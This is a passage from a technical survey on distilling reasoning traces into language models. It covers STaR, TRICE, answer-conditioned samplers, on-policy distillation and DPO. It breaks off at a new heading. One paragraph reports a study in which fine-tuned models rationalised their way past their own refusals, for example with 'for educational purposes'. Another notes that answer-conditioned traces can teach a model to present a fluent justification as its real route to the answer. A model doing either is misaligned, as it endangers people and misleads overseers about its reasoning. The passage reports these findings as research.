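Chandra and colleagues tested whether traces need correct answers at all. They sampled 64 solutions per problem from Gemma-2-27B, sorted them by final answer, and trained smaller models on right-answer traces, wrong-answer traces or solutions written by people. These are the best accuracies that the student Gemma-2-2B reached, in percent:

| Test | Human solutions | Wrong-answer traces | Right-answer traces |
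|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school word problems | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| MATH500, competition problems | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MBPP, short Python programs | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Countdown, an arithmetic game | none available | 16 | 36 |

Training on the wrong-answer traces worked better than training on the correct human solutions on all three tests that had both. Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the wrong-answer traces contain many sound steps. In a sample of ten from the Gemma teacher, six had only minor problems. The second is that the teacher's traces are closer to the student's own distribution. At the start of training on the MATH problems, the student's average loss was 0.86 on human solutions and about 0.58 on the teacher's traces, whether their answers were right or wrong.

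To test the second explanation, they had the teacher paraphrase the human solutions without adding details. This raised the student's score on MATH500 from 17% to 20%. A larger student, Gemma-2-9B, went from 30% to 37%, its best result from any training set. However, perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to the model, fell only from 4.00 to 3.87. Such a small change may not account for the whole gain, and a paraphrase can also make a solution clearer.

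Their own results show that closeness is not enough. They asked the teacher for traces with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with right-answer traces. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 23% with no flawed traces to 18% when a quarter of the set was flawed, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when every trace was flawed. The starting loss stayed between 0.55 and 0.59, so all the sets were about equally likely under the student model, and the difference in accuracy came from the reasoning in them. Right-answer traces also gave clearly better results on Countdown, where the solution must hit a target number exactly. The human solutions were a weak baseline too, since Gemma-2-2B already scored 17% on MATH500 with four worked examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning.

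Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a similar result with longer traces from a stronger teacher, Qwen3-8B. They trained Olmo3-7B, an open model, for 16 epochs on 400 traces. It scored 40.0% on the 2024 AIME when trained on wrong-answer traces and 37.3% when trained on right-answer traces. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 29.3% with wrong-answer traces and 23.4% with right-answer traces. Right-answer traces did slightly better on the 2025 AIME. Teachers fail more often on hard problems, so the wrong-answer set probably contained harder ones, which may have offset the damage from the errors. Filtering out wrong answers can therefore do harm if it leaves mostly easy problems, even though right-answer traces are usually better for the same problem.

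Familiarity also matters less for larger students that train for longer. In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) collected two teachers' answers to 12,000 mathematics problems. For each problem, they selected either the most or least likely answer under the student. After one epoch, the likely answers gave better results on nearly all of the ten tests for students of every size. After five epochs, the likely answers still gave better results on most tests for students with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, but the unlikely answers gave better results on six of the ten tests for the 7-billion-parameter student and nine of the ten for the 8-billion-parameter one.

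Many of the leads at 8 billion parameters were only one or two points, and each score was the best of 20 checkpoints, or saved versions of the model. The students also differed in their earlier training, so size may not be the only cause. Because the selection rule uses the probability of the complete response, it tends to pick short ones, as in the kayak example. Still, familiar traces had a much larger and more consistent lead early in training than at the end, so a short trial run can lead to the wrong choice of data for a long one.

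### Where to cut a trace

Every training run has a maximum sequence length. Kopiczko and colleagues discarded traces of more than 10,000 tokens, while other developers cut long traces off at the limit. Cutting them off keeps more data but removes the end of the trace, which contains the conclusion.

*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (Hwang, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of shortening traces. It divides each trace into steps at blank lines and keeps the beginning, the end, or both without the middle. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100,000 OpenThoughts traces averaged 65.8% on three tests when the traces were complete and 67.5% when the middle, about 20% of all tokens, was removed. The average fell to 62.2% when training used only the beginning and 59.9% when it used only the end.

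Across four combinations of model and data, removing the middle of each trace raised the average by 0.6 to 1.7 points. These gains are small, since solving one more AIME problem raises such an average by 1.1 points. The results show more clearly that the middle is the safest part of a trace to cut. A 32-billion-parameter student scored only 60.1% after training on traces condensed by a language model, compared with 73.5% after training on the originals. Hwang and colleagues suggest that condensing disrupts the patterns of words and reasoning that the student would otherwise learn.

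Some traces continue long after the answer is settled, with repeated checks and new doubts. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*, gave a 27-billion-parameter model the task of deleting this part from 4,780 right-answer traces. It could not rewrite anything, and the final answer stayed. They then trained two students on the original and the edited traces from each of two teachers:

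| Student and teacher | Original traces | Edited traces |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen teacher | 36.3 | 45.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DeepSeek teacher | 41.1 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen teacher | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeek teacher | 81.3 | 83.3 |

The scores are averages over three mathematics tests. With the DeepSeek traces, the edit also shortened the Llama student's responses from about 5,000 tokens to 1,900.

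Cutting a trace helps only if the cut comes after the reasoning is complete, so shorter traces alone do not explain the improvement. He and colleagues trained a small model to find the cutting point and compared its cuts with random ones that removed a similar amount of text on average. The Llama student scored 49.3% with the learned cuts. With the random cuts it scored 29.0%, far below its score with the original traces. The comparison omits the students' scores before fine-tuning, so part of the benefit for the weaker Llama model may be that the edited traces did less damage than the originals.

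The best length also depends on the problem. *Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment* (2026) reports that keeping more of the start of each trace generally improved scores on AIME problems but lowered them on the easier MATH500. A single cutoff for a mixed set will therefore be too short for some problems and too long for others.

### Few traces many times, or many traces once

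Kopiczko and colleagues found that training repeatedly on a small set of reasoning traces can work better than training once on a larger set, even though more data usually helps in machine learning and repetition risks memorization. They fixed the number of gradient steps at 51,200, with one trace per step. Olmo3-7B trained for 128 epochs on 400 traces beat the same model trained for one epoch on 51,200 traces by 12 to 26 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, the 2025 AIME and GPQA.

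Most of the improvement came well before 128 epochs. The average score was 17% after one epoch on the full set, 37% after eight epochs on 6,400 traces and 39% after 16 epochs on 3,200, then stayed level. At that point the student's top prediction matched the next training token 98% of the time. Kopiczko and colleagues recommend using this token accuracy to decide when to stop training. Loss on held-out traces was a poor guide because it rose while test scores improved. Too much repetition can also lower scores. Qwen3-4B peaked at 29% after eight epochs and fell to 12% after 128.

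Much of the benefit came from learning to finish. On GPQA, Kopiczko and colleagues counted how many of Olmo3-7B's responses ended before the limit of 30,000 tokens:

| Training | Finished | Correct, all responses | Correct, finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch on 51,200 traces | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 epochs on 12,800 traces | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 epochs on 3,200 traces | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

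Accuracy tripled overall but hardly changed among finished responses. The model that rarely finished may have finished mainly on easier questions, in which case the last column understates the improvement in its reasoning. Even so, the table is consistent with repetition mainly teaching the student to finish long traces. Before buying more data, a developer who sees a low score after one epoch should check how many responses were cut off.

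Ren and colleagues found that repeating traces and adding more distinct ones both help. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 640 steps in three ways. One pass through 20,000 traces gave 48.0% on the 2024 AIME, and eight passes through 2,500 traces gave 61.7%. Eight passes through 20,000 traces, with eight times as many traces in each step, gave 66.0% but used about eight times as much computation as either of the other runs.

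The value of more data also depends on the teacher. When Kopiczko and colleagues increased the training budget from 6,400 to 25,600 steps, the best average pass rate over several attempts rose from 55.0% to 66.6% with traces from the 8-billion-parameter teacher, but fell from 54.0% to 49.5% with traces from a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher.

These results cast doubt on both approaches from 2025. A small set of traces can work, as s1 and LIMO showed, but part of its success may come from repetition, because the s1 team trained for 5 epochs and the LIMO team for 15. Large sets remain useful if the teacher is good and the student trains on each trace more than once.

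### Signs that the student has copied only the style

Long responses are often the first sign that this training is going wrong. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, response length rose sharply early in training while scores on several tests fell, sometimes below those of the base model. The students kept returning to unproductive approaches. With more training, the larger students' responses became shorter and more accurate. A student with 1.7 billion parameters, which had picked up the teacher's verbosity but not its reasoning, kept writing long responses and gained little or nothing on any test, even in mathematics.

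Dang and colleagues saw a cruder version of this in small student models trained on unlikely answers. On one trigonometry problem, a 1.5-billion-parameter model repeated the question and then wrote "2023" over and over, while a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the same equation twice and never finished.

Long responses during the early dip are a reason to continue training. After many epochs, they suggest that the student is too weak for the data, but they can also be a sign of overtraining. When Ren and colleagues doubled the step size, kept it constant and trained for 16 epochs, scores fell on most tests and responses grew longer again.

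Training on traces can also weaken skills that the traces don't cover. Hwang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on OpenThoughts traces, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 4% to 38%. Its score on one version of TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, fell from 37.1% to 32.6%, and its scores on three other general tests fell by about one point or less. Kopiczko and colleagues found that repeating 200 traces for many epochs caused less forgetting than training for one epoch on a larger set with the same number of steps.

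The loss of safety training was more serious. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned models on mathematics traces and then gave them harmful requests. The models complied much more often than before, frequently after justifying it with phrases such as "for educational purposes". Such rationalizations appeared in 6% of the base model's responses and 67% after fine-tuning, compared with 31% after training on only the final written solutions to the same problems. The long traces had apparently taught the model to keep looking for a way around obstacles, including its own refusals.

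### Errors that compound

Kopiczko and colleagues compare SFT to behavioral cloning, which trains a robot or other agent to copy an expert's actions. Both have the weakness that Lambert describes. The student learns only to continue from someone else's earlier steps, so after its own first mistake it may be in a situation that no demonstration covers.

A simple model shows how fast this can grow. Suppose the student leaves the teacher's path with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and, in the worst case, never returns. The expected number of steps off the path in a trace of $T$ steps is

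$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[1 - (1-\varepsilon)^t\right] \approx \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2} \quad \text{when } \varepsilon T \text{ is small}.$$

If the student makes a mistake on 1 in 1,000 steps and never recovers, a trace of 100 steps has on average about 5 steps off the path, and a trace of 200 steps has about 19, almost four times as many. If the student recovered from every mistake within one step, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence of how well the student will do on long traces, unless it can also recover from mistakes.

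Long traces from a reasoning model include wrong turns and corrections, so they give the student some practice in recovering from mistakes. In a comparison by Ren and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter student scored 66.0% on the 2024 AIME after training on complete traces and 17.0% after training on the clean solutions that followed them. Training on traces from Countdown, which contain much trial and error but almost no mathematical knowledge, still produced a score of 41.7%. These results fit the idea that students learn backtracking from demonstrations, although complete traces also give the student more tokens in which to work.

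However, the corrections in these traces address the teacher's mistakes, and a weaker student makes different ones. To practice recovering from its own mistakes, the student has to train on traces it wrote itself.

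## Training on the model's own traces

A student model would learn nothing from copying all of its own traces, because the changes to its probabilities cancel out on average. Developers therefore need a way to identify the useful text. An answer checker can select whole traces, and a teacher model can score individual tokens.

### Keeping the attempts that reach the right answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, start with a pretrained model, a set of problems with known answers, and about ten worked examples. They then repeat four steps:

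1. The model attempts every problem once, with the worked examples in its prompt.
2. Where it fails, it tries again with the right answer in the prompt as a hint.
3. A program keeps every trace that ends in the right answer and deletes the hint from the prompt.
4. The developers fine-tune the original pretrained model on these traces and use the result in the next round.

Without the hint, the process eventually stalls, because a problem the model never solves never enters the training set.

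Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, which solved fewer than 1% of two-digit sums when given only worked examples. After 16 rounds of training on its own traces, it solved 89.5% of sums with one to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained to give answers directly. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, it scored 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for direct training and 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. A random guess passes the answer check on one in five of these questions, so this method can also keep traces that don't support their answers.

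STaR samples at a temperature of zero. Phan and colleagues explain that this makes lucky guesses less likely, but it also yields less varied traces. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning instead samples several attempts at each problem and trains on the right ones, which can vary in their reasoning. In one example from *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023), several traces for the same problem reach the answer 10, some with two calculations and others with one. Discarding the wrong attempts also loses information. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) points out that they are especially informative on problems that a model solves only some of the time.

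### Sampling and fitting as expectation-maximization

Both methods resemble expectation-maximization, a standard way to train models with latent variables, which here are the reasoning traces. The first step infers the latent variables from the data and the current parameters. Sampling traces at a temperature of one and keeping the correct attempts does this exactly, since the kept traces are samples from the posterior. The second step is fine-tuning, which changes the parameters to make those traces more likely. The two steps then repeat.

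In the example with four traces for 29 + 57, the check would keep about ten copies of the sound trace A and five of the flawed trace B from 100 attempts, and none of C or D. A policy that fitted these samples perfectly would write A two thirds of the time and B one third, so its pass rate would rise from 0.15 to 1 in one round. Real training takes longer because one network has to fit thousands of problems from a few samples each. More rounds would not remove trace B, because it passes the check just as A does.

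### Why hard problems get little weight

Suppose a developer samples 20 attempts at each of two problems, with pass rates of 0.8 and 0.05, and trains the model on the correct traces. On average, the training set will contain 16 traces for the easier problem and one for the harder problem. This gives the easier problem 16 times as much weight, although the model has less left to learn from it.

The gradient shows the same effect. Training on every correct attempt follows the gradient of the pass rate $p$, which equals $p\, \nabla \log p$. Expectation-maximization aims to raise $\log p$, whose gradient lacks the factor of $p$. Phan and colleagues identified this weighting by $p$ in STaR in 2023. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derived it for rejection-sampling fine-tuning and described the bias toward easier questions as previously unnoticed.

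Giving every solved problem the same total weight corrects part of this imbalance. It doesn't help with problems that have no correct attempts, which are common when the pass rate is low. At a pass rate of 0.01, all 20 attempts fail 82% of the time.

When Phan and colleagues tested STaR, it failed to produce a valid trace for about 20% of the training problems in GSM8K and 8% of those in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 varied reasoning tasks. The model also memorized the traces it had. Each round trained it on a fixed set for many steps, and by the end the loss was below 0.01 on 19 of the 27 tasks. Sampling at a temperature of zero would then almost certainly produce the same traces again, so the model would have little new to learn in the next round.

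### One stored trace per problem

Phan and colleagues designed their own method, TRICE, to avoid these problems. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the model writes one trace for each problem, usually with the answer in its prompt, and a program stores it.
2. At each training step, the current model attempts a small batch of problems without the answers.
3. If a new attempt is right, it replaces the stored trace. Otherwise the old trace stays.
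4. The gradient step raises the log-probability of the stored traces that are right. It skips any problem that has none.

This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample from a difficult distribution through repeated random updates. Each replacement is a fresh draw from the current posterior. A problem with pass rate $p$ waits $1/p$ attempts on average for a replacement, so one with a pass rate of 0.05 keeps the same trace for about 20 attempts. It still counts as much as an easy problem each time it comes up. However, an old trace may no longer be typical of what the model would write.

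TRICE also learns from wrong attempts. For each problem with a right stored trace $z$ and a new attempt $\tilde z$, it uses the gradient

$$\nabla \log p_\theta(z \mid x) - \beta\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tilde z \mid x),$$

where $z$ is the stored trace after any replacement, and $\beta$ is the share of new attempts that were right on the other problems in the batch. The second term is a control variate, a quantity with an average of zero that makes an estimate less noisy. The average is zero for the reason given at the start: pushes toward a model's own samples cancel. Take the raw score of trace A, which has probability 0.10. The gradient is 0.90 when the model samples A and −0.10 otherwise, so the average is 0.10 × 0.90 − 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.

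With $\beta = 0.9$, a correct attempt has a weight of only 0.1, because it is also the stored trace and its weights of 1 and −0.9 nearly cancel. After a wrong attempt, the stored trace has a weight of 1 and the attempt has a weight of −0.9, so a model that is usually correct learns mostly from its failures. With $\beta = 0.1$, a correct attempt has a weight of 0.9 and a wrong attempt has a weight of only −0.1.

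Phan and colleagues compared the methods on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model. They did not change its weights but trained a short sequence of vectors placed before the prompt. These are the accuracies in percent, sampling at a temperature of zero:

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without traces | 19.4 | 70.4 |
| Human-written traces | 58.6 | not reported |
| STaR | 53.5 | 62.0 |
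| Rejection sampling | 77.9 | 64.6 |
| TRICE without the control variate | 72.8 | 67.8 |
| TRICE | 74.7 | 72.8 |

TRICE beat STaR on both datasets. On GSM8K, it also beat training on human-written traces. Phan and colleagues suggest that imitating human solutions teaches style more than substance, because describing how someone expresses an argument takes more information than describing the argument itself.

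The paper's summary also lists rejection sampling among the methods that TRICE outperformed, but on GSM8K rejection sampling scored three points higher than TRICE. Even a version of TRICE that started from human-written examples reached only 77.7%. TRICE had a clear advantage only on BIG-Bench Hard, where most tasks had just 150 training problems.

### Traces written with the answer in view

When the pass rate is very low, a developer can wait a long time for a right attempt. STaR's hint avoids the wait by having the model work toward a known answer. Zhou and colleagues train a separate model for this purpose, an answer-conditioned sampler $q(z \mid x, y)$, which writes a trace after reading both the problem and the answer. The theory behind it is a lower bound on the log-probability of the right answer:

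$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid z, x)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x, y)\,\|\,p_\theta(z \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is high when the sampler's traces lead the policy to the right answer. The second subtracts a penalty for traces that the policy would be unlikely to generate without the answer. Updating the policy to raise the bound makes useful traces more likely, and updating the sampler to raise it brings the sampler closer to the posterior.

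For 29 + 57, the true value is log 0.15, or −1.90. A sampler that writes A two thirds of the time and B one third matches the posterior, so the bound equals the true value. A sampler that always writes A gives a bound of log 0.10, or −2.30, and one that always writes B gives log 0.05, or −3.00. As with the posterior weights, A ranks above B only because the policy already wrote A more often.

The sampler can also learn to copy in the answer without deriving it. This happened when Phan and colleagues trained a model with the answer in view. That model's traces differed from the ordinary model's by a KL divergence of only 0.61 before the final-answer section, compared with 42.5 within it.

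To reduce this risk, Zhou and colleagues train the sampler, whose prompt includes the answer, on traces that a model wrote without it. They give more weight to traces that lead to a right answer more often. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned a reasoning model and a sampler on about 17,000 problems with traces from stronger models. The sampler then wrote eight new traces per problem. They scored each trace by how often it led to a right answer and how much more likely the reasoning model was to write it than the sampler was. They trained the final model on each problem's original trace and its highest-scoring new one.

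The average score on five mathematics tests rose from 51.4% with the original traces alone to 55.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 58.5% to 62.8% for an 8-billion-parameter one. A 32-billion-parameter model improved less, from 70.3% to 72.0%. When the new traces for the 4-billion-parameter model were written without the answer, its average was only 48.2%, so the benefit came from the hint and not just from more traces.

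In *RAVR*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model can explain answers it could not find. They gave the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 the answers to 50 hard questions that it had failed eight times each. On more than half of them, the model wrote reasoning that another language model judged coherent and free of any sign that its writer knew the answer. The lack of such signs is less impressive than it sounds, because the prompt told the model to write as if discovering the solution and never to hint that it had seen the answer.

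Lin and colleagues also prove that conditioning on the answer makes useful traces more likely. They define a trace's usefulness as the probability of the reference answer given the trace, so A and B are equally useful. The proof applies to the exact posterior, but a model with the answer in its prompt may write quite different traces. A fluent justification can therefore pass the checker and convince a reader. Training on it with the answer removed from the prompt teaches the student to present such a justification as how it found the answer.

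### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation does not need an answer checker. The student generates a rollout, and the teacher computes the probability it would have assigned to each token. Training then moves the student's distribution closer to the teacher's on that rollout.

The goal is to reduce the KL divergence of the student $\pi_\theta$ from the teacher $\pi_T$. Let $s$ be the text so far and $a$ a possible next token. At this point, the divergence is

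$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \log \pi_T(a \mid s)\right].$$

Its gradient has two parts. One comes from changing the student's probability in front of the brackets, and the other from changing the logarithm inside them:

$$\sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \log \pi_T(a \mid s)\right] + \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

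The second part is the average push toward the student's own samples, which is zero. Replacing $\nabla \pi_\theta$ with $\pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$ turns the first part into an average over tokens sampled from the student. To reduce the divergence, training moves against this gradient, so it multiplies $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid s_t)$ for each sampled token $o_t$ by the advantage

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(o_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid s_t).$$

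The advantage is positive if the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does, and negative if it gives a lower one. The derivation holds the earlier text fixed, so it leaves out how each token affects later ones.

Suppose the student continues "9 + 7 =" with "15 so carry", and treat each word or number as one token. The probabilities are invented. The last column is the advantage times 1 minus the student's probability, which is the push on that token's raw score:

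| Token | Student | Teacher | Advantage | Push on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.40 | 0.01 | −3.69 | −2.21 |
| so | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.18 | +0.09 |
| carry | 0.20 | 0.80 | +1.39 | +1.11 |

The wrong sum, "15", gets the largest penalty. The teacher scores the next two tokens with "15" already in the text, so the student also learns what to do after making this mistake. An answer checker would give all three tokens the same reward.

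### What on-policy distillation improves

In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) compared teacher-written and student-written traces by training a 0.6-billion-parameter student with larger teachers, keeping the loss the same. With the same number of training steps, student-written traces raised average accuracy by 1.8 points, and by 3.6 points when the traces could be up to 4,096 tokens long. Student-written traces take more computation because the student has to write new ones throughout training. In one comparison, training on teacher-written traces reached the same score with much less computation.

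In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) used distillation to raise a 1.5-billion-parameter student's score on three years of AIME problems from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to its teacher's 39.3%. When they gave the original student up to 1,024 attempts on some problems and checked solutions by hand, they found no problem that only the trained student could solve. Distillation had mainly made the student more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. However, the teacher had been trained with reinforcement learning from the same starting model, so the student may have had few new methods to learn from it.

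Much of the scoring may be unnecessary. In *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained students on only one or two tokens per trace, those with the most positive or negative advantages. This usually matched or beat training on every token, and even one random token per trace improved the students. Some of the best results came with an increase in the KL divergence from the teacher, so becoming more like the teacher overall cannot fully explain the improvement.

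### Collapse into long and repetitive text

On-policy distillation can also fail badly. Cui and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter base model with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The student's accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 5.4%, while 99.4% of its responses reached the limit of about 8,000 tokens and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher reached the limit in 2.1% of its own responses, and none were severely repetitive. The failure did not show in the loss, which decreased smoothly throughout.

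The problem was visible before training. When Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's responses by average advantage, the highest-ranked were longer and more repetitive than the rest, and almost none were correct. This is probably because both models can predict the next token once a text repeats itself, so the advantage is close to zero. That is a relatively high score, because at any point in the text the average advantage over the student's possible tokens is minus the KL divergence, and so can never be above zero.

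*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes how length can hide errors when training averages the advantage over a response. Suppose the advantages in a wrong 400-token response add up to −40, an average of −0.10 per token. If the student adds 1,600 predictable tokens with an advantage of zero, the average improves to −0.02 even though the reasoning is no better. The paper also reports the opposite failure in another pair of models, where the student ended up producing extremely short responses with high advantages.

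*When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) attributes some of the growth in length to a mismatch between the teacher's and student's end-of-text tokens. If the student gives its own token a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives that token 0.001, the advantage is −6.8. Training then discourages the student from stopping, even where the teacher would also have stopped. Developers can check for this mismatch before training.

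Several remedies limit the damage. Cui and colleagues computed the loss only on responses that ended before the length limit. This raised average accuracy on four competition tests from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though only about 10% of the responses remained. Starting from a student that had already had supervised fine-tuning prevented the collapse and gave 16.4%, although that student was also stronger to begin with. *Demystifying OPD* (Luo, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) combines a penalty for moving away from a reference model with a mixture of rollouts, and reports an average improvement of 7.2%.

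Another remedy is to change the loss. The divergence derived above averages over the student's tokens, and it can make the student concentrate on very few continuations. Zhao, Xin and colleagues found that mixing in the opposite divergence, which averages over the teacher's tokens, prevented this loss of variety and the growth in length. Accuracy fell little or not at all if the added divergence had enough weight.

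### Teacher scores late in long traces

A teacher may score the start of a student's trace reliably but the end unreliably. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, had a 1.5-billion-parameter student begin AIME solutions and a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish them. As the student's part got longer, the teacher reached the right answer less often and gave its top choice for the next token a lower probability. That probability stayed much higher when the teacher continued its own text. The fall in accuracy alone does not prove that the teacher's scores had become useless, since a long opening may contain mistakes that are hard to repair.

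Training results also suggest that scores late in a rollout can do harm. Averaged over three AIME tests, a student trained with on-policy distillation scored 36.4% with a limit of 3,000 tokens per rollout, 37.2% with 9,000, 37.4% with 16,000 and 35.1% with 39,000. The differences are small, but the longest limit gave the worst result despite using the most compute.

If the teacher is so uncertain that it gives every token the same probability, the advantage is highest for the tokens to which the student gives the lowest probability, so training pushes the student to become uncertain too. The formula for the advantage therefore doesn't support the argument by Liu, Lou and colleagues that an uncertain teacher leaves the student to reinforce its own habits.

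The proposed remedy adds a reward for tokens that make the teacher more confident about the next token. At the 39,000-token limit, this raised the average from 35.1% to 39.3%. At 3,000 tokens it lowered the average from 36.4% to 33.9%, so it is useful only for long traces. When the reward had too much weight, the student wrote repetitive text that made the teacher confident but did not solve the problem.

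A simpler alternative is to reuse one set of traces throughout training. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, sampled the traces from the untrained student and had the teacher score them once. They still recalculated the student's probabilities at every step, so the advantages changed as the student learned. This method beat on-policy distillation in 14 of 17 pairs of models, by up to 13.6 points, and trained up to 11.4 times faster. In the other three pairs, it was at most 2.6 points behind.

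The benefit depended on how similar the two models were at the start. Zhao, Fu and colleagues measured this as the share of their 64 most likely next tokens that the models had in common, averaged over the student's traces. For a 4-billion-parameter student with an overlap of 62.5%, training on the fixed traces gave an average score of 57.4% on four competition tests, compared with 44.9% for on-policy distillation. For a pair with an overlap of 89.3%, both methods averaged 74.1%.

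They suggest that when the models differ a lot, new rollouts grow longer and drift into text the teacher cannot judge well, while the original student's traces tend to be shorter. Cutting long traces did not solve the problem, since complete traces worked better than their first quarter, half or three quarters with the same total number of training tokens. Teacher-written traces also did worse than the fixed student traces in both pairs tested, so it still mattered that the traces came from the student, even an earlier version of it.

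In these experiments, supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's traces before distillation lowered the final score, but in Cui and colleagues' experiments it prevented collapse. The starting models may explain the difference. Cui and colleagues began with a base model that solved almost nothing, while Zhao, Fu and colleagues began with models that could already follow instructions and write usable traces.

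## Ranking traces and training on the preferences

STaR and rejection sampling discard wrong attempts, but preference training can use them as the worse half of a preference pair. What the model learns then depends on what the pair compares and on who or what does the ranking.

### What is compared and who ranks it

A preference pair can compare two whole responses, two possible next steps after the same beginning, or two final answers. Even when responses are ranked only by their answers, the model is usually trained on the traces too. In *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a scoring model to rank responses by their final answers alone, because traces are long and full of trial and error. In training, they then treated each trace as better or worse along with its answer.

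People prefer traces that convince them, while an answer checker rewards any trace that reaches the correct answer, regardless of how it got there. A judging model can assess qualities that no program can check, such as clarity, but it has its own biases. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, cite evidence that length, formatting and similarity to the judge's own writing can influence its choice.

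The cheapest way to rank responses uses no judge. A developer samples one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and assumes that the stronger model's response is better. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on one pair of small models and found that it agreed with the judgments of OpenAI's GPT-4o 80.5% of the time. Training on these rankings rewards everything that distinguishes the stronger model from the weaker one, including its habits of style.

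### From a preference to a loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. It gives each response $o$ a score $r(o)$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $o^+$ to $o^-$ at

$$P(o^+ \succ o^-) = \sigma\big(r(o^+) - r(o^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}.$$

Nobody observes these scores, but the best policy under a KL penalty, $p^*(o) = p_{\text{ref}}(o)\, e^{r(o)/\beta} / Z$, reveals them. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

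$$r(o) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(o)}{p_{\text{ref}}(o)} + \beta \log Z.$$

The term with $Z$ is the same for every response to one problem, so it cancels when two scores are subtracted. DPO puts the policy under training in the place of $p^*$ and minimizes the negative log-probability of the recorded preference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o^- \mid x)}\right).$$

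Each logarithm is a log-ratio, the amount the response's log-probability has changed since training began. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one has a log-ratio of −3. The margin is then 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, and the loss is about 0.47. At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is about 0.69.

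*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the gradient of this loss into a part that raises the chosen response and a part that lowers the rejected one. Both parts have the weight $\beta\,(1 - \sigma(m))$, where $m$ is the margin. In the example, the weight falls from 0.05 at the start to 0.1 × 0.38, or 0.038. Pairs that the policy already separates clearly therefore have little further influence.

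Because the loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, values of −1 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one also give a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47, even though the chosen response is now 37% as likely as it was before training.

### Small shifts over long traces

A trace's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so small changes per token add up to a large change in a long trace. If training raises the log-probability of each token in a 10,000-token trace by just 0.001, the trace's log-ratio rises by 10. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this adds 1 to the margin.

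Suppose the rejected trace has only 2,000 tokens, and the log-probability of each also rises by 0.001 nats. Its log-ratio rises by 2, so the margin is 0.1 × (10 − 2) = 0.8. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37, even though the log-probability per token rose equally in both traces.

A smaller $\beta$ makes the loss less sensitive to such shifts. Zhu and colleagues searched over several values and used 0.01 for DPO on all three of their reasoning models. Curci and colleagues instead divide each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. In the example, this makes both averages 0.001 and the margin zero. But it also makes a single decisive error count for less in a long trace than in a short one.

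### A preference about answers, trained on one trace

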